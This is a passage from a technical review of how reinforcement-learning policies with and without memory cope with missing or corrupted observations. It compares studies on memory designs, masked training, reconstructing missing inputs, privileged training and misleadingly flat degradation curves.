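The choice of PPO could also matter. *Experimental Study on The Effect of Multi-step Deep Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (Meng, Gorbet and colleagues, 2022) compared PPO with TD3 and SAC, two other common algorithms for controlling robots. PPO tended to do worse than both under full observation but better under partial observation. A ranking of memory designs trained with PPO may therefore not hold for agents trained with other algorithms.

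### Memory designs in paired games

POPGym Arcade, which has fully observable and partially observable versions of each game, gives a very different ranking. Wang and colleagues trained seven memory designs and a memoryless network with a simple form of Q-learning, using five seeds. The table shows average returns on the easy level, first for the fully observable version and then for the partially observable one. MinGRU is a simplified GRU.

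| Game | Memoryless | LRU | MinGRU | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BattleShip | 0.70 → 0.20 | 0.69 → 0.67 | 0.63 → 0.51 | 0.20 → 0.13 |
| Breakout | 0.86 → −0.01 | 0.77 → 0.49 | 0.75 → −0.27 | −0.58 → −0.67 |
| MineSweeper | 0.72 → 0.45 | 0.74 → 0.65 | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.61 → 0.43 |
| Navigator | 0.88 → −0.20 | 0.91 → 0.44 | 0.89 → 0.33 | 0.81 → 0.12 |
| Skittles | 0.84 → 0.41 | 0.83 → 0.52 | 0.80 → 0.39 | 0.81 → 0.27 |

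The LRU, which was fragile on the robots with failing sensors, had the best overall return here. In BattleShip, it lost almost nothing when the earlier hits and misses disappeared, while the memoryless network lost 0.50. But in Skittles, where the falling blocks flicker, the MinGRU and the transformer both scored lower than the memoryless network.

Wang and colleagues note that their transformer carries no internal state from one training update to the next, so it struggles with tasks that require a long memory. This can't fully explain its results in Skittles and Breakout, because both games require only a fixed number of recent screens. In Breakout, the transformer scored −0.58 even when the ball was always visible, so it had failed to learn the game.

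A larger memory can both help and hurt an agent. In BattleShip and MineSweeper, Wang and colleagues varied the number of memory layers and the size of the internal state. A larger internal state tended to narrow the Observability Gap, the difference in return between the fully and partially visible versions of a game. They suspect that agents with small memories confuse different histories. Beyond a certain point, however, extra layers worsened the Memory Bias, the loss in return that memory causes on the fully visible game. The four-layer recurrent agents in the sensor-failure study may have had a similar problem.

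Wang and colleagues warn against treating their results as a ranking of memory designs. They compared designs with the same internal state size, and matching them by number of parameters or training time instead could change the order. The scores also most likely come from tests with the same observation conditions as training.

### Value estimates that depend on old screens

To find out what the trained agents use their memory for, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each past screen affects the agent's current Q-values. They calculate how much the Q-values at step n would change if the pixels of screen t changed slightly, and divide by the total for all screens up to n:

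$$\delta_Q(t)=\frac{\sum_a\lVert\nabla_{o_t}Q(\hat s_n,a)\rVert_1}{\sum_{i=0}^{n}\sum_a\lVert\nabla_{o_i}Q(\hat s_n,a)\rVert_1}$$

Here o_t is the screen at step t and ŝ_n is the memory's output at step n. The shares add up to 1. In a fully visible game, the current screen contains everything the agent needs, so an ideal agent would give it a share of 1.

Screens from the first two-thirds of the episode substantially affected the trained agents' final Q-values in every fully visible game and for every memory design, even though the networks had a connection that let them bypass memory entirely. Wang and colleagues call this spread of influence across the episode value smearing. They also found it in agents trained with PPO and DQN and, in one game, in an agent trained to predict only its immediate reward.

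Value smearing needn't lower a policy's score under normal conditions. Successive screens resemble each other, so a network can estimate the current position partly from older screens and still be right. The estimate can go wrong when older screens become unreliable, as they do when some go black.

### How one bad observation can affect later actions

Relying on many screens could also make a policy more robust, because each screen would matter less. Wang and colleagues tested this by recording trained agents' episodes, adding noise to a single screen, and running the frozen networks on the altered recordings. In CartPole, noise in one screen could still change the LRU agent's preferred action 50 and 100 steps later.

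To test whether the noise had affected the memory or only the layers that process images, the researchers shuffled the first few observations of an episode without altering any of them. The later Q-values still changed, so the memory must have carried the effect forward. The same thing happened with a transformer.

The LRU's update rule shows how an error can last this long:

$$h_t=\Lambda h_{t-1}+Bx_t$$

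Λ multiplies each part of the internal state by its own factor. If a bad observation changes x_t by Δ and all later inputs stay the same, then k steps later the state is still off by

$$\Lambda^k B\Delta$$

In the sensor-failure study, the LRU's settings for this factor range from 0.9 to 0.999. After 100 steps, almost none of the error remains at 0.9, but about 90% remains at 0.999. A factor close to 1 therefore preserves useful information for a long time, but also preserves errors for just as long.

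A frozen policy trained on full screens could therefore lose more with memory than without it. Suppose 1% of screens go black at random. A memoryless policy receives unfamiliar input on 1% of steps. If each black screen disturbed a recurrent policy for 50 steps, including the step when it appears, about 39% of all steps would be affected:

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 0.39$$

This is a pessimistic case, since a disturbed internal state doesn't always lead to a worse action. Wang and colleagues measured changes in Q-values and preferred actions on recorded episodes, not the points an agent would lose. In live play, an agent might recover by reacting to the results of a wrong action. A black screen may also disturb an internal state less than random noise does. The 2015 recurrent agent, for example, never trained with black screens but still kept more of its score than the frame-stacking agent.

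### Agents trained on noisy and flickering data

Jeen and colleagues studied zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent first learns from recorded data, without rewards, how a simulated body moves. It then receives a task, defined by rewards for some of the recorded observations, and must perform it without further learning.

Their agents use a method called forward-backward representations (FB). A forward network F predicts where the body will go, and a backward network B describes the states it could reach. The agent summarizes a task as a vector z, the average of B(s) weighted by the reward for each state s. It then estimates Q-values as

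$$Q(s,a)=F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

Under partial observation, the agent can misjudge its current state, which makes F inaccurate, or misjudge which states earn reward, which gives it the wrong z.

The agents trained on data with the same noise or flicker (q = 0.8) as the test, so this is another matched test. The oracle was an FB agent trained and tested on full states. The percentages below are each agent's overall score as a share of the oracle's.

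| Body and condition | Memoryless | Stack of four | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, flicker | 38% | 23% | 36% |
| Cheetah, noise | 45% | 24% | 32% |
| Quadruped, flicker | 16% | 47% | 92% |
| Quadruped, noise | 21% | 72% | 98% |
| Walker, flicker | 12% | 81% | 80% |
| Walker, noise | 53% | 67% | 68% |

The memoryless agent scored less than half of what the oracle did in five of the six cases. On Quadruped, the GRU recovered almost all of the loss. On Walker, it did about as well as a stack of four observations. On Cheetah, neither kind of memory improved on the memoryless agent.

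The memoryless agent's 12% on flickering Walker is surprisingly low, given that it received the full state on 80% of steps. The flicker probably damaged its training as well as its behavior at test time. Every hidden state appears in the data as the same row of zeros, so a network without memory has to learn that this one state can come before or after almost anything. An agent trained on clean data might score higher than 12% under the same flicker, because it would have learned how the body moves without this corruption. Jeen and colleagues don't report the oracle's performance on flickering states, a result that would have provided the full-to-partial comparison.

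They also compared types of memory on flickering Walker. The GRU outperformed both a transformer and a state-space model in every variant, and training collapsed when both F and B used one of the alternatives. The researchers gave each design an internal state of 1,024 numbers, which meant a width of 32 for the transformer, a quarter of the width Vogt-Lowell and colleagues used. The small transformer's failure is therefore weak evidence against larger transformers.

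### How far the results conflict

The recent studies favor three different designs, and only one of them favors the transformer. The table compares them with the 2015 full-to-partial test.

| Study | Training | What goes missing | Average gap | Best design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausknecht and Stone | Full observation | Whole screen | 1.1 steps at q = 0.9, 10 at q = 0.1 | LSTM, ahead of a screen stack |
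| Vogt-Lowell and colleagues | Probably matched | Sensors, mostly in groups | About 1.1 steps | Plain transformer |
| Wang and colleagues | Probably matched | Objects and markers in games | From 2 steps to most of an episode | LRU |
| Jeen and colleagues | Matched | Whole state | 1.25 steps | GRU |

Much of the apparent conflict with the 2015 results disappears when only matched tests are compared. Recurrence gave no consistent advantage in Hausknecht and Stone's matched tests, so the weak recurrent results in the sensor-failure study are broadly in line with theirs. Their result in favor of recurrence came from policies trained on full screens, and none of the three recent studies reports scores from that kind of test.

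The 2015 agents also had different baselines. DRQN's baseline most likely received ten screens at a time, while the feed-forward network in the sensor-failure study received only the current readings. At q = 0.1, all ten screens are black 35% of the time, but an LSTM may still hold information from before the gap. When outages average 1.1 steps, an agent can hardly benefit from such a long memory.

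How observations are hidden probably matters too. A black screen has no details for a network to misread, whereas a failed sensor group leaves an observation that is partly right and partly zero. In the single-seed results on patient records, the recurrent network handled missing time points best and missing channels worst. Those results concern predictions rather than actions, but they show how recurrence could help with flicker and hurt with masking.

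Ni and colleagues mention two studies from 2021 that lend a little more support to the 2015 result. In both, policies with memory withstood adversarial attacks better than memoryless ones, although neither kind had trained against an adversary. These results may not carry over to random gaps in observation, because an adversary chooses its changes to do the most damage.

### A comparison that would settle it

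The most useful experiment would train a memoryless network, a frame stack, a GRU, a state-space model and a transformer at q = 1, freeze them, and test them on the same patterns of missing observations. All five should use the same learning algorithm and receive similar amounts of tuning, and the designs with memory should train on equally long histories.

The length of the gaps needs to vary separately from q. In the two-state failure model, an average outage of d steps at observability level q requires

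$$p_{\text{recover}}=\frac1d,\qquad p_{\text{fail}}=\frac{1-q}{qd}$$

At q = 0.6, for example, a recovery probability of 0.1 and a failure probability of about 0.067 give outages of ten steps. Repeating the test with outages of 2, 10 and 50 steps would show whether recurrent policies keep an advantage at every length or only when outages last longer than the frame stack. Running each test twice, first hiding the whole observation and then a single sensor group, would separate the effects of flicker from those of masking.

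Vogt-Lowell and colleagues have already trained most of these agents with working sensors, so they could run much of the experiment without new training. A second run with failed sensors still flagged as "working" would show how much the unfamiliar flags contribute to the loss.

Another run could test whether bad observations corrupt the memory. While the whole observation is missing, the experimenter would leave the recurrent policy's internal state unchanged instead of updating it with zeros as input. A higher score would mean that the updates during gaps had been hurting performance overall. A lower score would mean that the network had probably been using those updates to keep track of the task, even though it had never trained with gaps.

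## Which training methods prepare a policy for missing observations?

A policy trained under full observation gets no practice with missing observations, whatever kind of memory it has. Researchers have tried to fix this in three ways. Some fill in missing observations before passing the input to the policy. Others hide observations during training so that the policy learns to act without them. A third group uses the complete state to guide training but gives the finished policy only part of it. The methods also differ in how much a developer must know beforehand about what will be missing.

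### Filling in missing features

ORDER repairs the policy's input and leaves the policy unchanged. *Offline RL with Discrete Proxy Representations for Generalizability in POMDPs* (Gu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) presents it for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try out actions. The recordings contain complete states, but some features may be missing when the policy is used.

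Training has three stages. In the first, an encoder turns each feature i of the state into a vector ê^i and replaces it with the nearest of K learned vectors, called codes. A decoder then tries to rebuild the state from the codes. Training minimizes the average of

$$\lVert \Sigma(z)-s\rVert^2+\frac1M\sum_i\lVert \mathrm{sg}(\hat e^i)-z^i\rVert^2+\frac{\beta}{M}\sum_i\lVert \hat e^i-\mathrm{sg}(z^i)\rVert^2$$

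where s is the state, M is the number of features, z^i is the code chosen for feature i and Σ(z) is the rebuilt state. The symbol sg means that training treats the term in brackets as fixed. The first term makes the codes informative. The second moves each code towards the vectors it replaces, and the third, with β = 0.25, keeps those vectors close to their codes.

In the second stage, an ordinary offline algorithm called implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains a policy on the recordings, with codes in place of the states and no observations missing.

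In the third stage, the researchers hide random features in the same recordings and train a second encoder to predict the missing codes. This encoder is recurrent, so it can use earlier observations and actions as well as the features that are still visible. When the policy is in use, its input is

$$\tilde z^i=\begin{cases} z^i & \text{if feature } i \text{ is visible}\\[2pt] \text{a code drawn from the predicted distribution} & \text{if it is missing}\end{cases}$$

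The policy from the second stage then acts as if it had received a complete state.

Codes help when the missing value is ambiguous. If a robot's joint is equally likely to be bent far to the left or far to the right, a single bell curve fitted to both positions peaks in the middle, where the joint may never be. ORDER draws one of the two codes, and the policy was trained on both. The draw can still be wrong. ORDER also draws each feature separately, so the draws can contradict each other. If two missing joints always bend the same way, half the draws combine a left bend with a right one.

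The developer doesn't need to know which features will go missing. The third stage alternates between choosing again at every step which features to hide and hiding the same features for a whole episode. But the method requires recordings of complete states, and once deployed, the agent has to be told which features are missing.

### How ORDER compares with ordinary offline agents

Gu and colleagues tested ORDER on simulated walking and maze tasks, with five seeds and ten runs per seed. They compared it with three baselines. Two were ordinary IQL policies trained only on complete states and tested with features missing. One received zeros in place of the missing features, and the other received each feature's last known value. The third baseline was a recurrent agent trained on masked recordings.

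The scores appear only in charts, but the researchers describe how the ranking changed with the amount of masking. When a new set of features was hidden at each step, ORDER did best in most tasks. Its score usually fell slightly as more features were hidden, but it remained good even with more than 70% hidden. Both ordinary policies did worse, though repeating the last value worked slightly better than inserting zeros. The recurrent agent did worst in every case. It had done well when the same features were always missing, so Gu and colleagues suspect that the changing masks made its training unstable.

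ORDER also led in most tasks when features were missing for whole episodes, but its score fell more at high levels of masking. This test is much harder because a feature removed for the whole episode has no earlier reading, so the encoder must infer it from other features. When the missing features are redrawn at each step, the latest reading of a given feature is on average only 2.3 steps old with 70% missing and nine steps old with 90% missing.

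The researchers built two variants of ORDER to test whether the codes themselves mattered for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One used continuous representations instead of codes, and the other predicted the raw features. The researchers hid 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the features for whole episodes and plotted the predictions against the true values.

| Version | Match between predictions and true values |
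|---|---|
| Raw features | Poor from 10% hidden |
| Continuous representations | Worsens above 10% |
| Codes | Good below 70%, then worsens |

The scores followed the same order. Since all three versions could use the same history, ORDER's advantage comes at least partly from its codes.

Filling in missing observations can fail when they are too hard to predict. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Incomplete and Noisy Observations* (2019) compared several ways to estimate missing values, and none worked well on an inverted double pendulum when much of the data was missing. This may be because small errors in the pendulum's estimated position grow quickly.

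### Rebuilding the flow behind a vehicle

Two studies of aerodynamic drag show how much seemingly lost information a policy can recover from its observation history. As air flows past a blunt vehicle, swirls break off alternately from its upper and lower rear edges and increase drag. A controller can suppress the swirls by blowing and sucking air through two small jets. In a simulation, it can use pressure sensors in the wake, where the swirls develop, but a real vehicle usually has sensors only on its body.

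In *Active flow control for bluff body drag reduction using reinforcement learning*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a separate policy for each arrangement of sensors around a simulated square body. They tested each policy with the same sensors it had trained with, so these are matched tests. A drag reduction of 100% means that the controller has lowered drag to that of a steady flow without swirls.

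| Sensors | Input to the policy | Drag reduction |
|---|---|---|
| In the wake | Current pressures and last action | 101.96% |
| On the body | Current pressures and last action | 56.00% |
| On the body | 27 steps of pressures and actions | 97.00% |
| On the body | History of pressures, no actions | 67.45% |

Without a history of observations, the policy with body sensors achieved 45% less drag reduction than the policy with wake sensors. Stacking observations from 27 steps, or about two cycles of vortex shedding, recovered nearly all of the lost drag reduction, while stacking two steps barely helped. Stacks of 41 and 55 steps did slightly worse than 27, and 68 did worse still, possibly because the additional inputs made the network harder to train.

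The sensors' combined information mattered much more than their number. With a history, two body sensors did almost as well as 64, but with only one sensor, the average drag reduction was about 20% lower.

Plaksin and Rigas (2025), in *Domain Adaptation of Drag Reduction Policy to Partial Measurements*, kept the policy trained with wake sensors and rebuilt its usual input. They recorded both sets of sensors in the same runs, then trained a network T to estimate the current wake pressures from the history of body pressures and actions:

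$$T(\text{body pressures},\ \text{past actions})\approx\text{wake pressures}$$

In use, the original policy receives the estimate and its own last action. The developer has to know which sensors will remain and needs recordings from both sets, but doesn't have to train a new policy.

With a history of 48 steps, the rebuilt input brought drag close to the level that the policy achieved with real wake sensors. Plaksin and Rigas also trained a policy directly on the body sensors' history, and that policy did clearly worse. Their comparison may overstate the advantage of reconstruction, because Xia and colleagues had reached 97% by direct training. The two studies also used different rewards. Plaksin and Rigas rewarded only low drag, while Xia and colleagues subtracted the power used by the jets.

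In the 2025 study, longer histories generally helped, and a network with just one hidden layer was enough to rebuild the wake pressures. Xia and colleagues therefore probably got poor results with very long histories because the policy was hard to train, not because the histories lacked useful information. The wake policy itself also worked better when it was simple, as a version without hidden layers was less sensitive to errors in the rebuilt pressures than one with three large layers.

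The controller may need little of its action history beyond the last action. Drag reduction fell from 97% to 67% when Xia and colleagues (2024) removed every past action from the policy's input. Plaksin and Rigas (2025) found that a long action history made little difference, but their policy always received the last action.

### Practising with dropped frames

A policy can also learn to handle gaps directly if its training contains them. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping*, applied this idea to a transformer that predicts the next action from recent states, actions and the amount of reward still to be collected. Their method, DeFog, changes the training in three ways:

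1. It drops random frames from recorded runs and repeats the last visible frame in their place.
2. It gives the network the number of steps since that frame.
3. On the robot tasks, it finishes by retraining only the parts of the network that process this number and choose the action, usually with at least as many frames dropped as before.

On a simulated walking robot, with recordings from an expert policy as training data, DeFog scored only slightly lower at q = 0.2 than under full observation. The scores of an ordinary decision transformer and an agent trained with TD3 both fell close to zero once q dropped below about 0.33, although at q = 0.33 the latest frame was only two steps old on average. Neither had trained with missing frames, so their drops show the effect of training under full observation and testing under partial observation.

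With every frame visible, DeFog matched the ordinary transformer on the robot tasks, even though it had trained with 50% to 90% of frames dropped. In some Atari games, it scored higher. Hu and colleagues suggest that training with gaps forced it to learn more about how the games work. An earlier method, which trained on randomly delayed observations, scored lower than comparable agents at full observation. On one robot task, however, it outperformed DeFog when more than half the frames were missing.

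Dropping frames from the training data wasn't enough by itself. TD3+BC, another offline algorithm, improved slightly on two robots and collapsed on the third when trained with half the frames dropped. An old frame is still useful if the policy also receives its age. DeFog did worse without the number of steps since the last visible frame. With zeros in place of the missing frames, it did little better than the ordinary transformer, even though it had trained with those zeros.

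The length of gaps in training seems to matter more than the share of frames dropped. In one test, a visible frame was followed by a dropped one with probability 0.2, and a dropped frame by another with probability 0.9. The share of visible frames, q, was therefore 0.33, and outages averaged ten steps. These agents performed about as well as agents trained with 90% of frames dropped independently, where outages also averaged ten steps but q was only 0.1.

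A developer using DeFog doesn't need to know exactly when frames will be lost, but does need to choose a suitable rate for dropping them during training. Hu and colleagues chose different rates for different tasks. The agent also has to recognise when a frame is missing so that it can count the steps since the last frame it received. *Admissable* reports that, for three simulated robots, hiding the features whose loss does the most damage can prepare a policy better than hiding features at random.

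Training with missing observations can slow learning. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) tested random masking during training on agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts how a task will unfold. On six navigation and driving tasks, these agents learned more slowly at first than agents trained without masking, but their final scores were similar or slightly higher.

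### Acting through temporary blindness

In *Lights out*, Ordonez, Tromp and colleagues (2023) trained agents to keep acting when observations disappear at certain locations. When an agent receives no observations, it relies on an internal representation of what it has already observed. The training loss covers several steps at once, so the network has to learn representations that remain useful after the latest observation.

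The agents tolerated longer gaps in observation than those they had trained on, perhaps partly because of the multi-step loss. Developers therefore don't need to know exactly how long the gaps will last, but they do have to include some gaps in training.

Because these agents had practised with gaps, their success doesn't show how well a policy trained only under full observation would cope.

### Hiding extra objects during use

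*FlickerFusion* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2024) studies teams of agents that face more teammates, opponents or obstacles than they met in training. Its method deliberately hides the excess from the trained policy. Suppose an agent has trained with at most four opponents and now faces five. At each step, the method hides one of the five at random, so the network never receives more opponents than it did in training. Each opponent remains visible 80% of the time, and one that is hidden now has only a 20% chance of being hidden again at the next step.

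During training, the method also hides random objects so that the policy learns to act on incomplete views. The developer has to know how many objects of each type the policy trained with, but not how many it will face later.

FlickerFusion ranked first on 10 of 12 benchmarks. Koh and colleagues applied it to two standard networks, and it improved the networks' scores in 22 of 24 comparisons. When extra agents joined Repel, a game in which agents try to keep away from opponents, it raised one network's average score from 719 to 846 and the other's from 380 to 906. Without FlickerFusion, the second network needs untrained weights to handle the extra inputs, which may explain part of its larger gain.

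Hiding more than the surplus objects can lower performance. In a game of tag with extra agents, one version that hid a random number of objects scored −204.9, compared with −18.8 for the version that hid only the surplus. These experiments tested added objects rather than lost sensors, so they don't show how well FlickerFusion would cope with a sensor failure.

### Extra information during training

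A simulator often knows more than the finished policy will. Privileged training uses that information while the policy learns and takes it away afterwards.

*Training a Resilient Q-network against Observational Interference* (Yang, Hung and colleagues, 2022) describes an interference-resilient Q-network trained with an extra label marking each observation as clean or corrupted. The network learns to predict this label and has two separate branches for estimating Q-values. The true label selects the branch during training, and the network's prediction replaces it in use. Training reduces the network's error in predicting the label as well as the usual error in the Q-values.

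Yang and colleagues report that their network did better than the alternatives under black screens, frozen screens, random noise and deliberately misleading noise. The labels are most useful when a corrupted observation looks normal, as a frozen screen does. But the developer must know the type of interference in advance and be able to reproduce it in training.

Other methods use the full state during training. In teacher–student training, a teacher learns with the full state, and a student learns to choose the same actions from partial observations. In actor–critic training, the critic, which estimates future reward, can receive the full state, while the actor, which chooses the actions, receives only what will be available in use. Gu and colleagues note that methods with such privileged information usually assume one specific form of partial observation and need to interact with the task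 during training. By contrast, ORDER trains for many possible masks and uses only recordings.

### Why copying an informed teacher can fail

A student that imitates a fully informed teacher doesn't learn to look for information, because the teacher never needs to. Suppose an agent walks down a corridor and must turn left or right at the end. The correct turn gives a reward of 1, and the wrong turn gives 0. A sign shows the correct direction, but reading it reduces the reward by 0.1. The teacher already knows the direction, so it ignores the sign and gets 1. The student doesn't know the direction, so its best policy is to read the sign and get 0.9.

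If the student learns only by matching the teacher's action probabilities, the best match after history h is

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a\mid h)=\sum_s b(s)\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid s)$$

where b is the student's belief after that history. The teacher reads the sign with probability zero in every state, so the student's probability is zero too. Without the sign, the student turns left half the time and right half the time, and earns 0.5 on average. More examples don't help. Nor does asking the teacher to correct the student's own attempts, since the teacher would never recommend reading the sign.

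The same problem can lead a student to take unsafe risks. A teacher that observes its exact position can safely walk close to a ledge, but a student with only a rough estimate should keep its distance. A student that predicts a single average action can also combine two safe actions into a dangerous one. For example, if the teacher steers left around some obstacles and right around others, a student that can't observe which side is clear may steer straight ahead.

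Training the student on its own reward can solve these problems, because reading the sign then leads to a higher return. A critic with access to the full state can help, but it also needs the student's history, because reading the sign adds information to that history without changing the correct direction. A critic that receives only the direction and the student's position gives the same value before and after the student reads the sign, so reading it seems to have a drawback and no benefit.

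ORDER and the 2025 drag controller have a similar limit because both reuse a policy trained with full information. They can estimate what is missing, but the policy was not trained to act in ways that improve the estimate. This mattered little in their experiments, because no action could restore a masked feature or move a sensor into the wake.

### What the successes imply about the original loss

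If the wake-sensor controller was close to the best possible, the drag results imply that missing information causes a loss of no more than about five percentage points. The memoryless body-sensor controller lost 46 points. Unfamiliar input can't explain the difference, because that controller was trained with the same sensors it used in testing. It lacked the history it needed to use their readings properly.

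The DeFog results suggest a different cause, which is that the ordinary decision transformer wasn't trained on repeated frames and had no direct information about how old they were. It had a memory and trained on the same recordings as DeFog, yet its score collapsed at levels of q where DeFog kept nearly all of its own. Most of that loss was therefore avoidable, and memory alone didn't prevent it.

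FlickerFusion gives the clearest evidence that unfamiliar input can lower a score, because it improved results by removing information.

ORDER's results are harder to attribute to one cause. Its policy never trained with missing features, but it did well once the second encoder had filled them in. The ordinary IQL policies lacked both the encoder and the history it used, so comparing them with ORDER can't establish how much of the gap came from unfamiliar input and how much from a lack of memory. The raw-feature version also had that history but did worse than ORDER, which suggests that familiar input accounted for part of the gain.

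ORDER performed worse when more than 70% of features were missing for a whole episode. The remaining features may have contained too little information, or the encoder may have failed to use the information they contained.

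## What does a gentle fall show about a policy's robustness?

A degradation curve shows how much return a policy keeps when observations are hidden, but not why. At least four explanations fit a gentle curve. The policy may infer what is hidden. It may fall back on a default that happens to be safe, such as holding still or finishing its last movement. The hidden observations may duplicate information the policy still receives. Or the policy may hardly use its observations at all. These explanations lead to different predictions about what will happen when the gaps in observation get longer or the task changes.

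### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy infers what is hidden | Compare its internal activations with the screen hidden and with the screen revealed | The activations match, and they depend on what happened during the gap |
| It repeats a safe default | Replace its actions during gaps with a fixed rule, then lengthen the gaps | The rule scores as well as the policy at every gap length |
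| The hidden parts were redundant | Hide features one at a time, then in pairs | Losing one feature costs little, but losing certain pairs costs a lot |
| It hardly uses its observations | Train a blind policy, and show the original policy screens from another episode | Both score about as well as the original policy |

None of these tests is enough alone. For example, Hausknecht and Stone's loss ratio would be zero both for a network that perfectly infers the hidden screen and for one that ignores the screen and only counts time steps, since hiding the screen wouldn't affect the second network. To rule out the second case, a researcher could check whether the network's activations encode the ball's position while the screen is hidden.

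Longer gaps in observation hurt performance whether a policy infers hidden events or falls back on a default action, since even an ideal player eventually loses track of the ball. It is therefore useful to compare the policy with a fixed rule, such as "repeat the last action", at each gap length. If the policy beats the rule for gaps of two steps but not for gaps of ten, it has some ability to infer hidden events but loses it at some length in between. A recurrent policy may also need time to recover after each gap if the missing observations have corrupted its memory.

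A blind policy shows how much return is possible without observations, but not whether a particular network uses them. A more direct test is to show the network screens from another episode. These screens look normal, so a drop in score can't come from the strangeness of a black screen. If the score doesn't drop, the network isn't using what the screens show.

### High scores without observations in Atari games

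Atari games, which researchers usually run through the Arcade Learning Environment, are the best-known example of high scores that don't require observations. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that in almost all of the environment's games, the same actions from the start always led to the same result. An agent could therefore do well with an open-loop policy, which follows a memorized sequence of actions whatever appears on the screen.

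They demonstrated this with the Brute, a deliberately crude algorithm that stores every history it has tried, follows the best one found so far and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier evaluation with a different protocol, it outperformed the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues then added "sticky actions" to the environment. At each time step, the environment has a 0.25 probability of repeating the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. The table shows average scores over the last 100 training episodes, without and with sticky actions.

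| Game | The Brute | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders without sticky actions. Adding sticky actions cut the Brute's score by at least 60% on every game, and DQN's by at most 11%. A high score without sticky actions was therefore no evidence that an agent could respond to what it saw.

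Ordinary neural networks can also learn open-loop behavior. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) converted trained recurrent policies into finite-state machines, which have a limited number of internal states and fixed rules for moving between them. The machines for Bowling and Freeway ignored the screen. The Bowling policy began with a fixed series of actions and then repeated a loop, which would be hard to notice from watching it play. The Freeway policy always pressed Up, so its degradation curve would be flat down to q = 0.

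Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, looked for decision points, which are states of the machine where the next state depends on the observation. They removed all but one branch at each decision point and checked whether the score fell. They built two machines for each task, and the table shows some results for the one that used fewer units to encode observations.

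| Task | Decision points before → after | Score before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0 → 0 | 21 → 21 |
| Breakout | 4 → 0 | 404 → 404 |
| Pacman | 43 → 0 | 3,060 → 3,060 |
| Space Invaders | 102 → 0 | 1,820 → 1,820 |
| CartPole | 6 → 2 | 500 → 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 195 → 184 | 180.4 → 172.2 |

The method could reduce all seven Atari policies in the study to open-loop controllers without any loss of points. It could not do the same for the CartPole and Lunar Lander policies, so it doesn't remove the observations from every policy.

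But these results are better evidence about the games than about the networks. If a game always starts the same way and has no randomness, a deterministic policy plays it identically every time. A recording of its actions would earn the same score, even if the network's actions had depended closely on every screen. Such a network could still play much worse when a screen goes black, because the unfamiliar input might change its actions. The finite-state machines are also uncertain evidence of how much a network relies on the screen. For Boxing, one of the two machines had no decision points at first, but had 19 after a standard algorithm merged its equivalent states.

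The 2015 flicker experiments were run on Atari games before sticky actions were available. A recurrent network can use its internal state to keep time, so memorized timing might explain part of DRQN's advantage over the frame-stacking DQN. Any random actions during the test would have made this explanation less likely. Repeating the full-to-partial test with sticky actions would show whether the advantage remains when memorized timing no longer works.

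### A nearly flat curve for a robot controller

*Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* reports one of the smallest drops in success as more observations go missing. On five hard simulated tasks, its long-horizon controller succeeded in 48.4% of attempts when the probability of a missing observation was 0.35, 46.6% at 0.50 and 46.2% at 0.70.

The controller learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning, from ten demonstrations per task by a scripted expert. No observations were missing from the demonstrations, so the controller still went from full observation in training to partial observation in testing. But the result may not apply to policies that learned by trial and error.

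The paper's main text defines p as the probability of withholding the observation at each control cycle, but its appendix defines p as the probability that a whole attempt contains missing observations. The scores of a competing controller, 3D Diffusion Policy, fit the main text's definition better. With nothing missing, this controller succeeded in 99% of attempts at an assembly task. Under the appendix's definition, only 35% of attempts would have contained gaps, so the controller would still have succeeded about 64% of the time even if every gap had caused a failure. It succeeded 15% of the time, so the gaps must have affected most attempts, and q is 1 − p.

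The scores for individual tasks make the curve look less impressive. The last column gives the scores for a version that plans the whole movement from the first observation and never updates the plan.

| Hard task | Nothing missing | p = 0.35 | p = 0.50 | p = 0.70 | Planned once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Hand insert | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
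| Pick out of hole | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Pick place | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Push | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.540 | 0.484 | 0.466 | 0.462 | 0.294 |

Most of the drop occurs before the curve begins. The average falls by 0.056 between p = 0 and p = 0.35, and by only 0.022 from there to p = 0.70. Assembly also raises the average because the controller never fails at it. On the other four tasks, average success falls from 0.425 with nothing missing to about 0.33 at p = 0.70, while the version that plans once scores about 0.29. The controller therefore loses roughly three-quarters of the advantage it gained from updating its plan on these tasks.

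The controller normally carries out 12 actions between updates, which helps explain the rest. If each update counts as one control cycle, then at p = 0.70 it receives a new observation every 40 actions on average. In a separate experiment with no observations missing, the same controller averaged 0.480 on the hard tasks when it updated its plan every 36 actions, close to its 0.462 at p = 0.70. Updating every four actions gave 0.478, so frequent observations had little value for this controller even when none were missing.

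The curve is therefore probably flat mainly because the controller keeps following a plan that remains valid for dozens of actions, which is a sophisticated version of a safe default. The controller does use some observations, since it always succeeds at Assembly, while the version that plans once succeeds only 30% of the time. But the curve is no evidence that the controller infers changes it can't see, because little in these scenes moves unless the robot moves it.

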